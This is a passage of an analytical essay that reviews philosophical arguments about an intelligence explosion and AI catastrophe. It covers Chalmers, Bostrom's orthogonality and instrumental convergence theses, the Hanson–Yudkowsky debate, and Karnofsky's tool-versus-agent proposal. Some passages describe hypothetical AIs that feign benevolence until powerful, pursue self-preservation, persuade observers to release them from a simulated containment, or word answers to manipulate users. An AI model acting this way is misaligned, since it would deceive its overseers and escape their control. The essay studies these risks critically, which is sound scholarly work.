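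The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that Chalmers had not shown that any existing method was extendible enough. A method may allow some improvement and then level off well short of superintelligence. McDermott also pointed to problems that probably become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. But people face the same problems and usually get by with approximate answers, so a machine could do much better than people without solving them exactly.

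### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some measure of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis is true, that machine is a 10% better designer than its makers, so it can build one that scores 121, and so on.

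The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. Chalmers imagined a 10% gain that leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%. The effect on the scores is enormous:

| Machines built in sequence | Score if every gain is 10% | Score if each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 |

In the last column, every machine is more intelligent than its maker, as in Good's argument, but the score never reaches 122. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect one column rather than the other.

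Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in people's ability seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing designed a computer, he said, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had training, colleagues and good timing, and several other people were designing computers in the same decade. The example is also about designing calculating machines, whereas the thesis is about designing minds.

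Even if returns diminish, greater speed might make up for some of the loss. If AI designers double the speed of computers every two years, and run on those computers themselves, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. The total time approaches four years, although physical limits would end the process before the speed became infinite. Chalmers distinguished this speedup from growth in intelligence, since a mind can run faster without becoming any better. Hutter (2012) drew the same distinction in his symposium paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and considered whether intelligence has an upper bound.

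Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure. Chalmers replied with a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with even more of that ability. But other abilities will grow with it only if they are correlated with it. A machine could become a far better programmer without becoming much better at diplomacy or war. Anyone who uses the argument to support the power premise therefore has to show that the ability that grows helps a machine overpower people.

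### Harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. Rapid growth does not always last. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

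Thorstad argues that good ideas usually become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent far more on research, as the progress from a given amount of research fell eighteenfold.

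The chip figures also suggest an answer to him. If chips doubled in power every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each doubling made the next about 14% harder. If AIs did the research, and each doubling let them do twice as much of it, their effort would double while the task got only 14% harder. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the one before. The first might take two years, the second 14 months and the third 8 months, so progress would accelerate even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

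This answer assumes that research needs only thinking. If each new generation of chips also requires a factory that takes two years to build, no amount of thinking will bring the next doubling sooner. Falling research productivity might refute the explosion premise when combined with such delays, but not on its own.

Part of Thorstad's criticism applies only to arguments that predict faster growth than Chalmers's does. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers slow for an explosion. That growth would still satisfy Chalmers's third premise, which allowed decades. But Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts such growth has to provide evidence, and Chalmers provided very little. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are the kind of evidence Chalmers lacked.

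### Hume, Kant and a world with no red pills

Chalmers mostly wrote as if a machine could have any values, however intelligent it was, but he did not take this for granted. In his account, David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could value anything, while Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". If the machines then rejected the values their makers had given them, they would do so in favour of better ones.

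This hope fails if a machine can be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, or rational without being moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he did not advise relying on Kant. He preferred that people enhance or copy human minds first, because such minds would probably keep human values. If other machines came first, he wanted the early ones to have a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

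Hanson had argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers answered that a machine much more powerful than people would have little reason to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. In the symposium, Hanson replied that such conflicts are common between generations, and that Chalmers's analysis added little to a simple extrapolation of history. The comparison with generations overlooks the fact that parents and children need similar resources to live, while a machine may have no use for breathable air.

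Chalmers also proposed creating early AIs inside a simulated world, where people could watch them for signs of danger before deciding whether to give them access to ours. If that world had simple physics and the AIs' minds ran outside it, the AIs would find no brain when they looked inside their simulated heads. He thought they would probably become dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the body.

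Chalmers called the ideal version of this plan the "leakproof singularity" and concluded that it is impossible, or at least pointless. People must observe the machine for it to be any use to them, but when they do, information from the simulated world affects ours. A superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could work out what to show its observers to make them let it out. People would therefore have to keep information about themselves out of the simulated world, including any hint that somebody had designed it. He still considered the method safer than giving early AIs bodies, and summed up part of his advice as "no red pills", after the pill that lets the hero of *The Matrix* leave a simulated world.

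But the test cannot show how an AI would treat people if it has never heard of them, and an AI that has heard of them may behave well only to get out, so the test is best at detecting openly dangerous machines.

### The Singularity Institute's version

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) put nearly the whole argument into a few pages. Following Omohundro, they argued that the danger is that an AI might use energy and other scarce resources that people need for something else. They dismissed stories of robots that resent their low status. They added that a dangerous AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, because being destroyed would prevent it from achieving its goals.

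They had two reasons to expect a sudden intelligence explosion. The first was that there would probably be a glut of hardware by the time somebody wrote the software. The second was that humans are "possibly the dumbest species" able to build a technological civilisation, since the first species to reach that point is unlikely to be far past it. The second reason is a good one for thinking that much higher intelligence is possible, but it does not show how quickly a machine would get there. They admitted that diminishing returns might slow it down.

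They thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because AI promises enormous benefits and an advantage over competitors, so they preferred to work on Friendly AI. They admitted that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, and claimed only that it might come soon enough to justify preparing for it.

Anna Salamon and Bostrom sketched the assumptions and evidence behind the intelligence explosion in an extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011). The Institute's fullest case for the explosion came a year later in a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI may well follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value unless somebody controls it.

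Muehlhauser and Salamon supported the second claim by listing advantages that a machine would have over a brain. It could run on more hardware, copy itself, edit its own code and share a single goal with all its copies. A person takes over twenty years to become a researcher, but copying a program that can already do research takes minutes. Copying could therefore cause a sudden change even if the proportionality thesis is false, because a million copies of an AI no more intelligent than a good researcher could outperform any human laboratory. They argued for the feasibility and explosion premises at length, but borrowed the convergent-subgoals premise from Omohundro and Bostrom.

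### The Golem Genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) focused on the value-specification premise. Muehlhauser and Helm used the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is simply very good at achieving its goals. They avoided the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty and other good qualities.

They asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated, for ever. It has the literal obedience of a golem, the servant of Jewish folklore. Each theory they considered goes wrong:

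| Instruction | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one very pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground |
| Never harm humans | Exploit any vagueness in the words "harm" and "human" |

They also cited evidence that people do not know their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs and asked which woman was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and some praised the smile of a woman they had rejected, although the one they had chosen looked solemn. Brain research suggests that the brain uses different processes to value the same option in habit and in planning, and that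 these valuations shift with circumstances.

The experiment is a good reason to distrust a written list of values, but weaker evidence that a machine could not learn people's values. People cannot explain how they recognise a face either, but programs learn to do it from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm rejected learning from examples partly because of the doubtful story about the camouflaged tanks.

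Their genie is also too literal to understand common sense, whereas a real superintelligence would presumably know what its makers had meant. The example therefore also depends on the goal-independence premise. Muehlhauser and Helm's preferred solution was to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, along the lines of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

### The orthogonality thesis

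Bostrom gave the goal-independence premise its name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He describes intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes along which agents "can freely vary", so an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal. The word "nearly" is needed because a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

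Bostrom's main reason for the thesis was that intelligence, by which he roughly meant the search for the best plan, can serve any goal. For example, a program that finds the fastest route to a hospital can just as easily find the fastest route away from a bank robbery. People underestimate the range of possible goals because they know only human ones. Bostrom wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but have nearly identical brains.

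Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, can object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover those facts. If anyone who fully understands a moral fact feels moved to act on it, the machine would then behave well. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone blocks this objection, but Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. He suggested that a machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might never acquire such beliefs despite being extremely intelligent. It might even be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

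Bostrom also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

A moral realist can answer that discovering moral facts takes only general reasoning, which a superintelligence would have in abundance. Bostrom's earlier writings give this answer some support. His 1998 definition required a superintelligence to surpass people in wisdom, and in 2003 he thought it could surpass them in moral thinking. A machine that couldn't recognize moral facts might not meet the 1998 definition, but it would be just as dangerous. The realist therefore also has to show that nobody could build a machine that plans brilliantly but lacks moral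 understanding.

The abstract in *Arguing orthogonality, published form* describes a later defence of a narrower thesis. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can pursue essentially any goal but would need impossible amounts of computing power. The next claims are that agents with arbitrary goals are physically possible too, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

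Chalmers raised a more practical doubt. He agreed that some designs keep a machine's goals separate from its reasoning, but thought it was not obvious that all AIs would be designed this way, or that this was an effective route to AI. The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but someone could accept it and still expect the machines people build to have fairly decent goals.

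### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's second thesis restates Omohundro's argument about drives. It holds that certain instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five, and gave exceptions to each:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
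|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | A copy would do the work equally well |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent's future self will pursue what it wants now | Others will deal with it only if it visibly changes its goal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It has reliable advisers, or learning costs too much |
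| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it returns |
| More resources | It can build and compute more | Rivals have already taken them |

Omohundro had expected machines to remove inconsistent beliefs because somebody could use bets to exploit the machines that held them. Bostrom pointed out that a machine has little reason to remove them if it doesn't expect to be offered such bets or refuses to bet. Intelligence can also be a waste once an agent no longer needs it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

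Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would seek unlimited resources is strongest for one without rivals. Such a machine could send out probes that build copies of themselves from whatever they find, so colonising much of the universe would take it little more effort than making the first successful probe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter to build defences, or to build computers for planning how to run the planet better. Because expanding would take so little effort, even a small benefit could justify it.

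He thought gathering resources might not be worth the effort for a machine that has rivals or lacks this technology, and he admitted that people did not fully understand the strategic questions. The thesis is therefore least certain for the first machines people would have to deal with, because those machines would still be competing with humanity.

### Which premises they argued for and which they borrowed

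In this table, "borrowed" means that the authors relied on somebody else's argument instead of giving their own.

| Premise | Chalmers, 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for | Argued for briefly | Borrowed | Absent: he asked what such a machine would want |
| Explosion | Argued for, with the missing assumption stated | Argued for briefly | Borrowed from Good | Absent |
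| Power | Asserted | Asserted | Borrowed | Asserted |
| Goal independence | Left open, though he leaned towards it | Asserted | Argued for briefly: skill at achieving goals does not imply good character | Argued for |
| Convergent subgoals | Silently assumed: a machine indifferent to people would not let them survive for long | Borrowed from Omohundro | Borrowed from Omohundro | Argued for, building on Omohundro |
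| Value specification | Asserted: a machine might satisfy our values by changing them | Argued for briefly | Argued for | Asserted |
| Containment | Argued for | Asserted: a dangerous AI may pretend to be safe | Argued for briefly, about rules | Argued for briefly: good behaviour may not last |
| Competition | Left open: he expected pressure to race, but thought people might stop | Argued for briefly | Absent | Absent |

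## Critics of the Singularity Institute's case, 2008–2013

Between 2008 and 2013, several people outside the Singularity Institute tried to work out exactly what it was claiming before deciding whether to believe it. The best known were an economist, two AI researchers, a charity evaluator and a blogger who wrote to dozens of experts. They mostly doubted that one machine would suddenly become far more capable than all others, or that it would pursue a badly stated goal with disastrous results. None of them argued that superhuman machines are impossible.

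### How long can a project keep its lead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson expected rapid change. By his rough estimates, humanity's numbers or output doubled every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. If the next change speeds up growth by a similar factor, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. But he doubted that a single project would keep the gains. The pioneers of farming and industry grew richer but did not displace everybody else, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaks between competitors.

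A hypothetical secret project that produces a millionth of the world's output and doubles its own output every month needs about 20 months to catch up with the rest of the world. If rivals learn its methods after six months, it has grown 64-fold but still produces less than 0.01% of the world's output. If it doubles every day instead, it catches up in about 20 days, long before rivals who need six months to learn its methods. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the project grows compared with how fast its secrets spread.

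Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors considering a company called UberTool, which planned to develop tools that improve one another and to keep the improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

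Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the process unchanged, because his team still had to invent things with ordinary human brains. If typing and filing take up 10% of the work of inventing, perfect tools for both make a team only about 11% faster. An AI that improved its own intelligence would also speed up the other 90%.

Yudkowsky's example of a runaway lead was the human species. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain or buy a share in it, so our ancestors kept its advantages to themselves. Hanson's examples involve competitors who could learn from each other. Software is much easier to copy than a brain, so Hanson's comparison seems better as long as several teams use similar methods and can steal or rediscover one another's ideas.

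Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull ahead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted them all and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output helps it improve itself. He thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would build on their early successes any more than human teams with tools do.

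Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which the book reprints. He asked what return a mind gets from using its thinking to become better at thinking. His main evidence that the returns do not fall steeply was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were ten times as hard as the one before, evolution should have slowed dramatically. But it took roughly two million years to get from the first australopithecines to *Homo erectus*, and somewhat less from there to *Homo sapiens*.

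This is reasonable evidence that bigger brains did not become much harder to evolve, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because much of what people can do comes from shared knowledge, as Hanson would point out. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down how it thinks returns change as a mind improves, and say which possibilities history has already ruled out.

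### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had been the Institute's director of research, but he directed only OpenCog, his own project to build a general AI. The Institute helped to fund OpenCog in 2008. When he later wrote about the project on his blog, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped it would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being completely certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

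Goertzel replied to the Institute's case in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. The scary idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together from his conversations with the Institute's supporters and their writing.

| Premise that Goertzel attributed to the Institute | His opinion of it |
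|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them | Doubtful: values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust |
| Past a certain level, a machine is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before a machine is obviously as intelligent as a very intelligent person, and the path to that level will be somewhat gradual |
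| Such an explosion is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design | Nobody knows: the odds depend on features that experiments with early AIs will reveal |

He thought the conclusion made sense for anybody who accepted all four premises.

The Institute's supporters did not entirely accept Goertzel's reconstruction. A commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started, objected to the second premise. The commenter thought the main problem was that programmers would never manage to give a machine roughly human values in the first place, because they underestimate how complicated those values are and settle for crude substitutes. Goertzel's reply does not address this version, since values may be very hard to write into a program even if they survive gradual change from one generation to the next.

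He also claimed that Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom all rejected the Scary Idea. Some readers asked for evidence about Bostrom, who had urged caution for years. But a person can urge caution and still think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. Yudkowsky later replied to this kind of criticism that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought a proof that an AI would keep its goal through every revision of its own code would give the AI a chance of working, and that most of the difficulty was in choosing the right thing to prove.

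Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters and study how they behaved, rather than work on proofs. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of problems.) Engineers usually learn by building and testing, and this approach would probably catch many mistakes. But it would not reliably catch the one in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, where a machine behaves well only because it is still weak.

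Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with what they agreed on, including that humanity is on a risky course in general. Goertzel apparently also accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and at least one reader was puzzled that he still rejected the Scary Idea. But the Scary Idea was that disaster is "highly likely", which is a much stronger claim than that it "could" happen, and Goertzel had complained in 2010 that the Institute's supporters confused the two.

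### Karnofsky and the perfect proof

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute (Karnofsky, 2012).

He restated the case much as it appears in the Institute's own papers: within 20 to 100 years, people might create a superintelligence that maximises a utility function and that nobody can stop, so researchers need a theory of how to make that function Friendly before anyone builds the machine.

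Karnofsky's first objection was that following this advice would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had designed a Friendly AI, had an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the machine on.

Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove their systems secure and still find mistakes in their proofs or in their definitions of security. Karnofsky added that an AI's programmers might define safety exactly as they intended but have intended the wrong thing. Or the goal might be fine, but the machine's picture of the world might contain a flaw that nobody notices until the machine has already changed a great deal. He thought complicated plans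 usually fail when people cannot test and correct them.

Karnofsky's objection strengthens the value-specification premise, because the Institute said stating a safe goal was very hard and he thought it was probably beyond anyone's ability.

Yudkowsky did not see how anybody could be 90% sure in advance that a careful team would miss something fatal. He argued that what people value must be complicated, but not endlessly complicated, because the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas rather than trillions. He also wanted a Friendly AI to include ways of detecting its makers' errors.

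That criticism of the figure is fair, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it. But someone deciding whether to switch on such a machine would not need to be 90% sure of disaster to refuse, since a 10% chance would be enough.

Muehlhauser (2012), the Institute's director, gave a different reply in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI is very hard and offered further reasons, for example that its builders might prefer a machine that makes them rulers of the universe. But he argued that not trying was even worse, because people would then almost certainly get an unfriendly AI. So, in his view, the first objection matters only if there is a safer way to proceed. Karnofsky disagreed because, even if his alternative failed, somebody might later think of a better one.

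### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was to build AIs that work like Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as two versions of a short program:

1. Work out which action would best achieve a given aim, using the data available.
2. If the program is a tool, explain the result to the user. If it is an agent, carry out the action.

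Karnofsky thought that programmers can choose to make a tool, since they can usually separate the two steps. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anybody, because neither step is an instruction to bring something about. It differs from the "oracle" in the Institute's papers, which is a machine with its own goals that people lock up and question. Karnofsky pointed out that Omohundro's argument about drives does not cover tools, because Omohundro defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts on them.

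He answered the objections he expected. Some people thought that a self-improving AI must be an agent, but he suggested that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could print a request. He also argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to beat his rivals would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too, so security measures against him would do more good than the theory.

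Yudkowsky replied that the instruction to "explain the result" hides most of the difficulty. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, nobody may be able to check that the protein will fold as the tool predicts. A useful tool has to select what to tell people, and its programmers have to define a good explanation. He and a LessWrong commenter showed how simple definitions could go wrong:

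| What the tool tries to achieve with its answer | What might happen |
|---|---|
| The user's expectations are accurate | It tells a sick man that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the prediction comes true |
| The user gets a result he would call good | It tells him something false, because acting on the falsehood leads to that result |
| The user is happy | It persuades him to take drugs |

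In each case, the tool chooses its words for their effect on the user, so it is an agent whose actions are answers. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid this by displaying its results according to fixed instructions. But a person could not use a fixed display of a billion chess positions. For the most advanced plans, people may have to choose between an explanation they cannot follow and one that the machine has worded for its effect on them.

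A plan can be dangerous even if the tool presents it accurately and clearly. The tool chose the plan because it scored highest on the stated aim. If that aim leaves out something people care about, carrying out the plan does the same damage as an agent pursuing that aim would. With a tool, somebody has a chance to notice the problem first, which helps a lot with a driving route but less with a new molecule, where problems are harder to spot.

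Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for a person's approval before acting. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program buys shares within microseconds, because waiting would defeat the purpose. Muehlhauser concluded that firms would have strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents, and that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He was right about the incentives. The first widely used language models only produced text, but companies soon connected them to other programs and sold them as agents.

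Karnofsky hoped people could use tools to work out how to build a safe agent, and he had not claimed that tools would make agents unnecessary. Muehlhauser accepted that a Friendly AI team might use tools this way if it could do so safely. The remaining disagreement was partly about how well people can understand complicated software. Yudkowsky mentioned the program that won the Netflix Prize for predicting viewers' film ratings. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways to do so.

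### Five steps at 80%

Karnofsky also objected that the Institute's scenario was more specific than it looked, because it required a sudden jump from specialised programs to a general superintelligence. If specialised programs kept improving instead, he argued, they might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He had raised a similar worry in a published conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn suggested research on hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved, but he admitted that nobody could yet say how valuable they would be, and Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his concern.

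He also suspected that Friendliness might not be a separate problem. The makers of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If programmers call a machine intelligent only when it does what they want, good behaviour may develop along with ability. Overall, he put the chance at over 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

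Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 that each added detail makes a story less likely, and his warning applies to this scenario too. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things: people build a superhuman AI, it gains a sudden lead, it acts as an agent, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody can stop it. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 33%.

The result changes if the steps depend on each other or if there is more than one way to get to the same place:

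| Assumption (each step still has an 80% chance, before any alternatives) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| The steps share a cause: half the time each has a 95% chance, and half the time 65% | 44% |
| The steps all happen or all fail together | 80% |
| Each step fails in a different fifth of the possible cases | 0% |
| The steps are independent, and each has an alternative that works half the time when the step fails | 59% |
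| There are two separate sets of five independent steps, and either set is enough | 55% |

Some of the real steps probably depend on each other. For example, a machine with a large lead is harder to stop, so those two steps tend to happen together. A machine might also become dominant without a sudden lead, because people gradually hand over control to it.

The method is easy to abuse in either direction. Somebody who wants a small number can divide the scenario into ten steps, give each 80%, and multiply them to get 11%. But if a step with an 80% chance is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89%, not 80%. Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

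Muehlhauser answered that the case for worrying about AI needs fewer assumptions than people think, and in particular that it does not need a sudden takeoff. His shorter version was:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. Machines do not necessarily do things we like.
3. People can do things now to make it more likely that they will.
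4. People should do those things now, because the work may take a long time and the change may come quickly.

If the change was sudden, he added, the cause might be a computing overhang rather than an intelligence explosion.

This version is much more plausible than the five-step scenario, partly because it claims less. Someone can accept all four statements and still think extinction is unlikely. One LessWrong commenter thought Muehlhauser had answered only part of the objection. The Institute's plans also depended on whether one AI would dominate or many would share power, how large a team it would take to build the first one, and whether anyone could define "friendly" clearly enough to program it.

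Supporters sometimes told Karnofsky that so much was at stake that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which a person can justify any demand by attaching a big enough reward to it. Yudkowsky rejected the argument too, and Muehlhauser replied that the Institute did not consider the chance tiny.

One of Karnofsky's minor objections was that people have not managed to get rid of mosquitoes in many places where they would like to, despite being far more intelligent and not caring about mosquitoes' welfare. He thought people would probably prefer an honest deal with mosquitoes, if one were possible, and that an AI might similarly prefer to negotiate with people. The comparison is only mildly comforting, because people are much easier to find than mosquitoes, which survive by being numerous, hardy and quick to breed.

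### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had grown out of GiveWell, and was one of the most important supporters of research on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he wrote that he had been wrong about why so few experts shared the Institute's concerns. He had assumed that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these.

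He gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and he found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers whose criticisms he saw used his argument about tools. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

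Technical progress also changed his mind. Reinforcement learning, or training by rewards, may make an agent easier to build than a tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. In 2012 he had thought both problems unlikely. He still saw some promise in tools, but now thought they were more likely to prove impractical.

These are good reasons to give up the argument that experts must know something, and to rely less on tools. They do not answer his other objections. When he explained why he had changed his mind about AI, he did not revisit his 90% estimate for a supposedly Friendly machine or the number of steps in the scenario.

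### Kruel writes to the experts

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a German blogger and frequent critic of the Institute on LessWrong, began sending AI researchers and others a standard set of questions. He asked when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might improve itself and how likely a badly designed AI was to cause human extinction. The research group AI Impacts later summarised the answers and counted 37 people. Among those who gave full figures, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035. Most seem to have found extinction implausible.

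Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was an exception. He gave 2028 as his date for human-level AI and put the chance of extinction within a year of its arrival at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

The interviews show that the Institute's view was unusual among the people who replied. They are weaker evidence that the view was wrong, because Karnofsky later found that many researchers had never thought much about it.

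In his own essays, Kruel divided the Institute's case into many separate claims. For example, he asked separately whether rapid self-improvement was logically possible, physically possible and affordable. He also argued that practical goals come with limits. Somebody who orders paperclips specifies a quantity, a budget and a deadline, and a machine that ignored such details could not do useful work. This is true of ordinary orders, but it depends on the customer remembering every limit that matters, or on the machine supplying the missing ones.

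### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought that a superintelligence would supply the limits missing from its instructions. He had argued in a paper with Goertzel that an intelligence explosion was probable. But in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, an essay of November 2012, he attacked the idea that a machine told to make people happy might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie makes this kind of mistake.

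Loosemore argued that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to overcome all human resistance, yet carry out a plan that contradicts nearly everything people have ever said about happiness. A machine that reasoned so badly about one sentence would presumably make equally stupid mistakes about other things. Its makers would notice these mistakes long before it became powerful, and it would be too incompetent to conquer anybody.

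Robby Bensinger, who later worked for the Institute, replied on LessWrong in September 2013 that the machine, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, would understand but not care. He added that programmers have to give an AI its goal before it is intelligent enough to understand their intentions, and that once it can understand them, it has no reason to replace the goal they wrote with the one they intended.

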